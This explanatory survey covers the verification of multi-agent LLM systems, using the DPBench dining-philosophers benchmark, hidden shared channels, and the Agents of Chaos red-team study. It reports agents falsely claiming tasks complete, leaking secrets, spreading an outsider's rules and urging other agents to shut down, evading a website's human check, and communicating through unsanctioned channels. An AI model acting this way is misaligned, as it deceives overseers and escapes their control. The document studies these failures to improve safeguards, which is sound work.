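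Herescu and Palamidessi (2001) showed in *On the generalized dining philosophers problem* that Lehmann and Rabin's programs can fail when the philosophers and forks aren't connected in a ring. Agents in a software project seldom share locks in a ring, so a designer can't simply copy these programs.

### The risk when five copies choose at once

Suppose five agents each reach for the left or right fork at the same moment. Each ends up holding exactly one fork only if they all choose the same side, because otherwise two neighbours reach for the same fork and one gets nothing. If each agent picks left with probability p, the chance of this is

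p⁵ + (1 − p)⁵.

If each agent flips a fair coin, the probability that all five pick the same side is 2 × 0.5⁵ = 6.25%. If each picks left with probability 0.95, it is about 0.95⁵ ≈ 77%. The choices are independent in both cases, but in the second they are so predictable that independence hardly helps prevent all five from matching.

Copies of one language model with the same prompt may well resemble the second case. They have the same weights and nearly the same context, so they assign nearly the same probabilities to each action. If one side is much more probable than the other, sampling rarely leads the copies to choose differently. For the same reason, identical agents share mistakes when they vote.

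Good reasoning does not prevent deadlock. In one recorded game, three copies of GPT-5.2 each decided to follow a "consistent order" and take the right fork first, so all three took their right fork and were stuck. A consistent order does prevent deadlock, but only if it applies to the forks themselves rather than to each agent's left and right.

If stuck agents put their forks back and chose again, even a strong preference would only delay them. With p = 0.95, the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.77¹⁰, or about 8%.

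### How DPBench works

The game with GPT-5.2 comes from *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026), a benchmark first published in February and later extended. At each step, an agent can take the left fork, take the right fork, release what it holds, or wait. It can see whether its two forks are available but not the rest of the table. After a meal, the program returns both forks.

In the simultaneous setting, all agents decide from the same view of the table, and if two reach for the same fork, the lower-numbered agent gets it. In the sequential setting, they act one after another, and each sees the results of earlier moves. The default prompt contains the rules, a warning about deadlock, and an instruction to maximise the group's meals and share them fairly. A run lasts at most 30 steps.

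The program ends a run and records a deadlock as soon as every agent is hungry and holds exactly one fork. This is stricter than the classical definition, because an agent could still release its fork on the next step. Even philosophers who followed Lehmann and Rabin's algorithm perfectly would sometimes be recorded as deadlocked.

The table gives the share of runs that ended in deadlock with the default prompt. The first three models had 20 runs per setting, and the other players had 30. A dash means no result is available.

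| Player | Five agents, simultaneous | Same, with messages | Five agents, sequential | Ten agents, simultaneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 65% | 0% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% | 60% | – |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 60% | 25% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 87% | 0% | 10% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 93% | 0% | 17% |
| Random choice | 13% | – | 0% | 0% |

In the simultaneous setting, four of the five models deadlocked far more often than players that chose their actions at random. The fifth, GPT-5.2, deadlocked in 25% of runs, which is too close to the random players' 13% to distinguish the two with so few runs. The random players still ate less than three of the models, at 0.30 meals per step compared with about 0.45 for GPT-5.2, Claude and Grok. Gemini ate 0.15.

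Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that language models coordinate well when they take turns. But random players never deadlocked in the sequential setting either, so avoiding deadlock there seems to require little skill. Claude's 60% deadlock rate in that setting has a different cause from its simultaneous failures. Claude chose "wait" for about 36% of its sequential actions, compared with 11% for Gemini, and the benchmark also counts runs that time out from waiting as deadlocks.

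Smaller groups deadlocked more often. With three agents, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 95% of simultaneous runs without messages and in all runs with them. The formula above predicts this trend, since a smaller group is more likely to all prefer the same side. But it doesn't explain why Gemini's deadlock rate fell as far as it did, from 90% with five agents to 10% with ten. If every deadlock arose in a single round, each agent would have to prefer the same side with probability 0.98 in the group of five and 0.79 in the group of ten. Either the agents' preferences change with the size of the group, or many deadlocks build up over several steps.

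### Which remedies worked

The researchers then changed the prompt, the communication and the agents' memory. They did this only with Gemini 2.5 Flash, in the simultaneous setting with five agents and 20 runs for each change:

| Change | Runs with deadlock | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| None (30 runs) | 90% | 0.146 |
| Prompt with rules only, no goals or warning | 100% | 0 |
| Predict what the neighbours will do first | 5% | 0.585 |
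| Sometimes wait a turn or two before acting | 0% | 0.275 |
| Even numbers take the right fork first, odd numbers the left | 0% | 0.733 |
| Three rounds of discussion before each action | 0% | 0.557 |
| Five rounds of discussion before each action | 5% | 0.532 |
| Memory of the last three steps | 85% | 0.146 |
| Memory of the last five steps | 90% | 0.272 |
| Memory of three steps, plus messages | 80% | 0.168 |

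The classical remedies worked. Under the rule about even and odd numbers, even-numbered agents pick up the right fork first and odd-numbered agents the left. This prevents deadlock, because the agents can all hold exactly one fork only if they all hold the one on the same side. Each of the 20 runs produced exactly 22 meals, which suggests that the agents followed the rule closely. The meals were shared unevenly, with a fairness score of 0.41 out of 1. One likely reason is that the lower-numbered agent wins every tie.

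The prompt about waiting is closer to Lehmann and Rabin's solution, since all agents get the same instruction and differ only in when they happen to act. It removed deadlocks, but the agents ate many fewer meals. A designer could probably do better by having the harness use a real random number generator to choose which fork each agent picks up first, which the experiment did not try.

The prompt that encourages agents to predict their neighbours' actions also advises them to consider waiting if everyone is likely to reach for a fork at once. The result therefore doesn't show that reasoning about others is enough by itself.

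Messages helped only when agents could read them before acting. In the ordinary version with messages, agents send them together with their actions, so neighbours read them one step late. In the discussion rounds, agents share plans and read the replies before anyone moves. Remembering earlier steps made no measurable difference.

Seeing no deadlock in 20 runs is still compatible with a true deadlock rate of up to about 16%, and these rules are only instructions in a prompt.

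### When agents do not do what they announced

DPBench also measures how often an agent's action matches its message. If an agent writes that it will take the left fork and then does so, the action counts as consistent. In the extended study, agents did what they had announced 76.2% of the time. The first version reported 29% to 44% for messages sent together with actions.

Some departures may be sensible, for example if a neighbour has meanwhile taken the fork. But they cause a problem for any formal model that treats a message as a commitment. Suppose the rule is that an agent that announces "left" then takes the left fork. If each of five agents does what it announced with probability 0.762, independently of the others, all five do so in only 0.762⁵ ≈ 26% of rounds, and a proof based on the rule does not cover the other 74%.

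If the formal model instead allows any action after any message, it also includes the run in which all five philosophers announce a sensible plan and then each pick up their left fork. The discussion then no longer helps prove that the agents avoid deadlock, so the proof must rely on a constraint that a program enforces.

With probabilities, the modeller can at least estimate the risk. Suppose the agents agree that one will take the right fork and four the left, and that an agent that breaks its word takes the other fork. They all end up on the same side if only the odd one out departs from the plan, or if only the other four do:

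0.238 × 0.762⁴ + 0.238⁴ × 0.762 ≈ 8.3%.

If the plan has two agents on the right and three on the left, the risk falls to 3.3%. Discussion can therefore prevent most deadlocks even among unreliable agents, because a broken promise does harm only when it puts everyone on the same side. A plan is safer when several agents differ from the rest than when it depends on just one to do so.

### Results with later models

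Hasan and BusiReddyGari published a second study in June 2026 with newer models. *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* is not a direct replication, because the agents take turns in a shuffled order, have only five turns each, and must choose "eat" as a separate action. With five agents and 30 runs per model, the results were:

| Model | Runs with deadlock | Meals per run |
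|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10% | 2.6 |
| Grok 4.2 | 10% | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 1.4 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 17% | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 0.5 |

The study reports meals as a share of all turns, and the table converts that share to meals per run. A meal takes three turns, so each agent can eat at most once and the group at most five times.

GPT-5.4 deadlocked in over half its runs even though its agents took turns, so taking turns does not reliably prevent deadlock in newer models. Mistral rarely deadlocked, but its agents never ate. It still received an average score of 0.827, close to Claude's 0.866, because the scoring formula gives a full point for avoiding deadlock and at most half a point for meals. A smaller DeepSeek model scored a perfect 1.0 because the software could not read any of its tool calls, so its agents did nothing. These scores show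 why a check for deadlock also needs a liveness property.

The researchers also trained Qwen3-14B on this score. After training, it deadlocked in 90% of runs and ate even less than before, but the differences are small and come from a single training run.

Larger groups again seem to have done better. GPT-5.4's average score rose from 0.454 with five agents to 0.965 with fifteen. Meals can add at most 0.1 to the score in runs this short, so at most about 14% of the fifteen-agent runs deadlocked.

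The same two researchers conducted both studies, and no one else seems to have replicated them. The second study has no random players for comparison, so a deadlock rate of 10% is hard to judge. Newer models have since replaced all those tested, and the prompts that worked for Gemini 2.5 Flash have not been tested on other models. The game is also much simpler than most shared work, because players have only a handful of possible actions and a program can check for deadlock at every step.

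## Agents that act outside their declared channels and roles

A proof about a multi-agent system covers only the channels, tools and roles that the modeller has listed. It treats anything else as impossible, which logicians call the closed-world assumption. The term comes from databases, where a program that finds no Sunday flight to Oslo in a timetable concludes that there is none. This is reasonable as long as the airline keeps the timetable complete. A model of the dining philosophers can list everything a philosopher might do, because the problem permits only a handful of actions. Most agents have far more options, so a list of what they can do is complete only if something prevents them from doing anything else.

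TraceFix's agents sometimes took locks in the wrong order, but the model included those locks. When agents affect one another by a route that is missing from the model, the resulting error can't be described in the terms a checker uses.

### Two reviewers and a shared folder

Suppose reviewers A and B both examine the change to the password-reset page, and the user wants two independent opinions. In the model, the coder sends the change to both reviewers, each reviewer sends a verdict to the planner, and there are no other channels. Let s be B's state and m the next message from the coder. The language model's output is a nondeterministic choice, so B's next state can be any member of a set N(s, m).

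An induction on the number of steps proves that A can't influence B. At the start, B's possible states are the same whatever A does. If they are the same after k steps, they are also the same after k + 1, because A affects neither s nor m. Computer scientists call this property noninterference.

Now suppose the harness also gives both reviewers a folder for temporary files, which the modeller left out as irrelevant. If F stands for the folder's contents, B's possible next states are really N(s, m, F), and A can change F. The induction no longer works, and the following trace is possible:

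1. A overlooks that the expiry check is missing and saves a note saying "expiry check is fine".
2. B looks in the folder for test data and reads the note.
3. B approves the change without looking for the expiry check.

The proof is correct, but it applies to a system without the folder. Neither agent has broken a rule. As an invented example, suppose each reviewer overlooks a fault with probability 0.1. If they are independent, both overlook it with probability 0.01. If B finds A's note half the time and then copies A's verdict, the probability rises to 0.1 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.055.

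The modeller can add the folder to the model, and the checker will return this trace as a counterexample. The developer can instead give each reviewer a separate folder, which makes the original model accurate. Neither repair reveals other channels missing from the model. Anything that one agent can change and another can observe may serve as a channel, including the length of a build server's queue. A modeller can go through the possible channels one by one if the agents have a short list of fixed tools, but there are too many to check if an agent can run any command.

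A more cautious model includes a store that every agent can read and write at any time. Noninterference then fails, but no unapproved version can go live if the program that publishes the page checks for approval itself. Adding the store separates the properties that a program enforces from those that depend on the agents communicating only through their declared channels.

In July 2026, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI evaluation exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

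### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) is the most detailed public account of agents in such an open setting. It describes six agents running on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to tools, lasting memory and messaging services. Each agent had its own virtual machine, could run any command on it, and could change any file in its workspace, including its own instructions. Most had email accounts. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used the language model Kimi K2.5 and shared a server on Discord, a chat service. Doug and Mira used Claude Opus 4.6 and shared another server.

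For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail. The paper describes sixteen cases, in five of which the agents resisted the attempt. Several cases contradict assumptions that formal models of agent teams commonly make:

| Common assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| Every message has a known sender | Flux took its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and posted its source code publicly to compare the two. It recovered after about six minutes. |
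| A conversation ends | A researcher told Ash and Flux to keep answering each other. They continued for at least nine days and designed a coordination protocol along the way. |
| An agent's abilities stay fixed | Doug taught Mira to download research papers. The website's test for human visitors blocked Mira's first attempts, but another address that Doug suggested worked. |
| Only the owner sets an agent's rules | An outsider gained lasting influence over Ash's rules. Ash then tried to get other agents to shut down, removed people from the server, and passed the rules on to another agent unprompted. |
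| Two agents judge independently | Doug and Mira both rejected a false claim that an impostor controlled their owner's accounts. Each took the other's agreement as support, although both had relied on one of the accounts in question. |

The nine-day conversation used only about 60,000 tokens, so it cost little. But it had no stopping condition, and Flux had also scheduled a job to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely. A limit on the number of messages would have ended the exchange.

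Jarvis, much like the reviewers with the shared folder, had a route outside its declared channel. It was supposed to reach its owner's email only through an interface, but it could also reach the storage where the mail server kept its data. A researcher urged it to edit the stored emails directly, and it refused each time. A model without this second route would have predicted these runs correctly, but it would not have shown that only the agent's refusals protected the emails.

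The agents also lost track of who could read what. Ash announced that it would reply to a researcher "silently via email only", then revealed in a public Discord channel that the researcher had given it a secret. It later described the episode on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The next day, acquaintances told the researchers that an unknown agent had put Ash on a list of "arrests". A model limited to the six agents would have left out this unknown agent.

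Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures can happen, not how often they do. Each case works like a counterexample, since a single trace can refute the claim that something never happens but can't show how likely it is. The setting was also unusual because the researchers were trying to provoke failures, humans started most of the agents' actions, and OpenClaw's scheduling functions often failed. Newer models have since replaced the Claude version they used, and some of the failures may already be rarer.

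### Tasks reported as complete

Some of the agents' reports were false. In one case, a researcher asked Ash to delete an email that contained a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so with the researcher's agreement it reset its local mail program, then reported that the secret was gone. But the owner could still see the email on the provider's website, and Ash had lost its access to the account.

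Suppose a monitor checks the rule that every request for deletion leads to *deleted* within an hour. Ash's run passes if the monitor sets *deleted* to true when the agent reports success, but fails if the monitor checks the mailbox on the provider's server. A check through Ash's own mail program might have found no email and wrongly confirmed the deletion.

The task-lifecycle model of Allegrini and colleagues has the same weakness if the host agent marks a sub-task as COMPLETED whenever an agent says it is. If that report is false, the sub-tasks that depend on it start from a false premise, even though every rule about the order of states holds. Other agents are unlikely to notice, since no agent in the study by Shekkizhar and colleagues checked a peer's factual claim against a source.

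A report can also be true but incomplete. When a researcher asked Ash to keep watching a file for changes, Ash started two background programs that would run forever and announced that the setup was complete. The lifecycle model has no state for a completed sub-task whose programs are still running, so the harness would have to track those programs separately.

In another case, a researcher complained that Ash had published their name without permission, and pressed for ever larger concessions. Ash declared over a dozen times that it was done responding, yet it answered whenever someone new addressed it, because it had no way to ignore incoming messages. The philosophers in DPBench also broke their announcements, but they could have kept them. Treating a message as a commitment therefore requires checking that the agent has the means to keep it, which a mute function in the harness would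 have given Ash.

### When past traces no longer describe the agents

Even a model that lists every channel can become inaccurate if the agents' behaviour changes. Such a change is called drift, and it particularly affects probabilities estimated from past traces.

The flight-booking controller had a 6.7% risk of an unconfirmed booking per run, based on per-round rates of 2% for unconfirmed bookings and 28% for confirmations. If the developer switches to a new language model and the 2% becomes 6%, the risk per run rises to 0.06/0.34 ≈ 17.6%, but the old Markov chain still gives 6.7%.

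A developer can watch for such changes by counting the unconfirmed bookings in each batch of 100 rounds and raising an alarm at six or more. If the rate is still 2% and the rounds are independent, a false alarm occurs in about 1.5% of batches. But if the rate has tripled to 6%, the alarm misses the change in about 44% of batches. Larger batches make detection more reliable but take longer to fill, and the risk is higher in the meantime.

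Changing either the language model or the prompt can cause drift. OpenClaw's agents can rewrite their own instruction files, so a prompt may change without the developer's involvement. An agent's behavior also depends on context. Ash refused requests from a researcher who posed as its owner in a channel where the two had already talked. In a new private channel, without that history, it accepted the same false identity and deleted its own memory files. A Markov chain with a single state for "request from an impostor" would have averaged over these two situations.

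The agents can also change one another's behaviour. Doug refused a researcher's request to move a file, while Mira complied. When the two later read each other's summaries, Doug warned that the request resembled an attempt at manipulation, and Mira said it would stop complying. This change made Mira more cautious, but it would still have invalidated an earlier estimate of Mira's behaviour.

The company that runs the language model can also introduce new outcomes. Quinn's answers on topics that are politically sensitive in China repeatedly broke off with an "unknown error", which would not appear in traces without such topics.

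A safety proof that treats the language model's output as a nondeterministic choice from a complete list of outcomes still holds when the model or prompt changes. It no longer applies when the agent gets a new tool, because the tool adds actions that aren't on the list.

### Objections from classical multi-agent research

Researchers had studied multi-agent systems for decades before language models, and some of them think that the newer field has ignored their work. In a position paper, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, make four criticisms:

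- **Social behaviour.** Developers train language models to answer users, not to cooperate or compete with other agents. An orchestrator or a prompt then makes them work together, and many supposed teams amount to a majority vote.
- **Environment.** Of around 110 papers on benchmarks and evaluation, most that describe their environment treat it as deterministic, although language models are not. Designers also assume that every participant is a language model that communicates in text.
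- **Coordination.** Only 22 papers explicitly model or discuss agents that act asynchronously, each at its own pace. For comparison, a public list of articles on such systems has more than 1,400 entries. Most agents also communicate in ambiguous natural language, although structured languages for requests and commitments have existed since the 1990s.
- **Emergence.** Of more than 60 papers that mention emergent behaviour, only a few define a clear way to measure it. Most describe whatever their authors found most striking.

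The third criticism is well founded and applies even to DPBench. La Malfa and colleagues name the dining philosophers as a problem that requires asynchronous agents, but DPBench's players all move at once or take turns. The survey, however, ended in 2025. TraceFix and ZipperGen, both from 2026, cover agents that proceed at different speeds, and both draw directly on older work on concurrency.

La Malfa and colleagues also argue that language models "provide no guarantees" because they are nondeterministic. This is true of a model's own choices, but it does not follow for the whole system. Conventional formal models already allow for unpredictable networks and users, and a program that refuses an unapproved version does so whatever the language model outputs. They accept that designers can build safeguards that trigger deterministically, and they recommend combining language models with formal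 planners and describing agents with Petri nets, a standard model of concurrent processes.

A deeper objection is that a verifier has less to examine in a language model than in many classical agents, whose programs store explicit beliefs, goals and plans and consult them before acting. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) compares the two traditions using the example of telling a system a new fact. A classical knowledge base stores the fact and uses it in every later answer, and a developer can trace each inference. If a user tells a language model that a company has a new chief executive, the fact affects only the current conversation unless another program stores it. The drawback of the classical approach is that people have to enter the knowledge by hand, and the system fails on questions they did not foresee.

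In *No future for LLM-based agents without Formal Dialogue Verification*, a paper at the multi-agent conference AAMAS, Nieves, Brännström and Guerrero (2026) conclude that language-model agents lack the explicit beliefs, intentions and commitments that verification usually relies on. Even if an agent has followed a protocol so far, nothing ensures that it will do so in the next turn.

They propose to verify what agents say. A verification agent questions the language-model agent, or observes its conversation with a person, and translates each assertion into logic. If P contains the rules of the dialogue, D the translated assertions and V the required properties, the check is whether

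P ∪ D ∪ V ⊬ ⊥,

meaning that the three sets together imply no contradiction. In their illustration, an agent asserts p → q and then q → r, although r must not follow from p. For instance, a refund agent might state that regular customers count as identified, and later that identified customers can receive a refund. Each statement may look harmless, but together they mean that being a regular customer is enough for a refund. If V describes a regular customer who must not receive one, the check finds the contradiction.

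The proposal is at an early stage, and the paper reports no experiments. Nieves and colleagues list the translation from free text into logic as an open problem. A contradiction does not show where the fault lies, because the required properties may be wrong. More seriously, the method checks an agent's statements, which Ash's reports show may not match its actions. A classical agent's stored beliefs help determine what the program does, but a language model's assertions about its intentions are text that may or may not influence its next action.

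### Keeping commitments in the program

Researchers who verify only the coordination layer can reply that many properties do not depend on what an agent believes. La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge a version of this reply, noting that industry frameworks run agents along fixed code paths and that simple orchestrators may be enough to coordinate them. In ZipperGen and Concordat, an agent follows the protocol in its next turn because the program gives it no way to deviate. This answers the objection about future turns for the actions that the program controls.

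This approach also restores part of what the critics find missing. A lock records which agent may use a file, and the monitor in *AgentVerify* keeps a token for each reply an agent owes. These are explicit commitments, although an ordinary program stores them outside the language model. A verifier can examine them, and they don't change when the developer switches to a new model. The program can refuse actions that violate a commitment, but it can't make an agent fulfil one. If a reply never comes, the program can only raise an alarm, ask again or give the task to another agent.

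The reply works as long as every relevant action passes through the program. The agents in *Agents of Chaos*, however, could run any command, install software and contact people by email, so a program that controlled only their Discord messages would have left many other routes open. The remedy is to remove capabilities, for example by giving each agent separate storage and a fixed list of network addresses, because adding rules to the protocol wouldn't have closed those routes. This makes the agents less useful. Mira, for example, had to try a second address before a download worked, and a fixed list might have blocked that address.

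Enforcement also can't determine whether a permitted action is sensible. Jarvis refused to give a researcher a social security number from its owner's mail, but then sent the full email, including the number. A program can forbid forwarding emails to strangers, but for an agent whose job is to answer strangers' emails, the rule has to depend on the content. The critics' argument is strongest here, because deciding what to disclose requires knowing who is asking and what each person is entitled to know. Shapira and colleagues found that their agents had no reliable representation of either.

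They consider part of this problem fundamental. A language model receives both instructions and data as tokens in its context, so it cannot reliably distinguish its owner's orders from text that merely looks like them. The harness can verify a sender's identity and restrict what unverified senders may request. But once the agent reads a stranger's text, that text can still influence what the agent does within its permissions.

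### A theory of the whole system

Miehling and colleagues argue for a wider theory that covers agents, people and their surroundings together. They define functional agency as the abilities to generate actions towards a goal, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. A thermostat has only the first ability. Their central claim is that a group can have more functional agency than any of its members, and that tests of individual agents therefore underestimate both the abilities and the risks of the group.

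The two-week experiment offers some support. Testing Ash or Flux alone would not have produced a nine-day conversation, and testing Mira alone would not have shown that it would change its policy after a warning from Doug. Both cases are good reasons to test complete systems, including the people who use them. They are weaker evidence that the group has new abilities, because Doug was already cautious before the conversation and Mira adopted Doug's view, which is ordinary influence between two agents.

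To show more than that, researchers would need a measure of group ability that could turn out negative, as La Malfa and colleagues demand in their fourth criticism. They suggest first distinguishing between outcomes that follow from the agents' objectives and new objectives that the group develops. Agents finding a loophole in how a program scores them would be an example of the first kind.

A systems theory currently provides no way to prove that two reviewers are independent or that a task ends, so it can't replace a verified protocol. Miehling and colleagues do not claim that it would bring immediate solutions. It would also need a boundary between the system and its environment, which they define as everything outside the system, including other people and other agents. No model can represent all of that in detail, so a model would probably still have left out the stranger that put Ash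 on its list.
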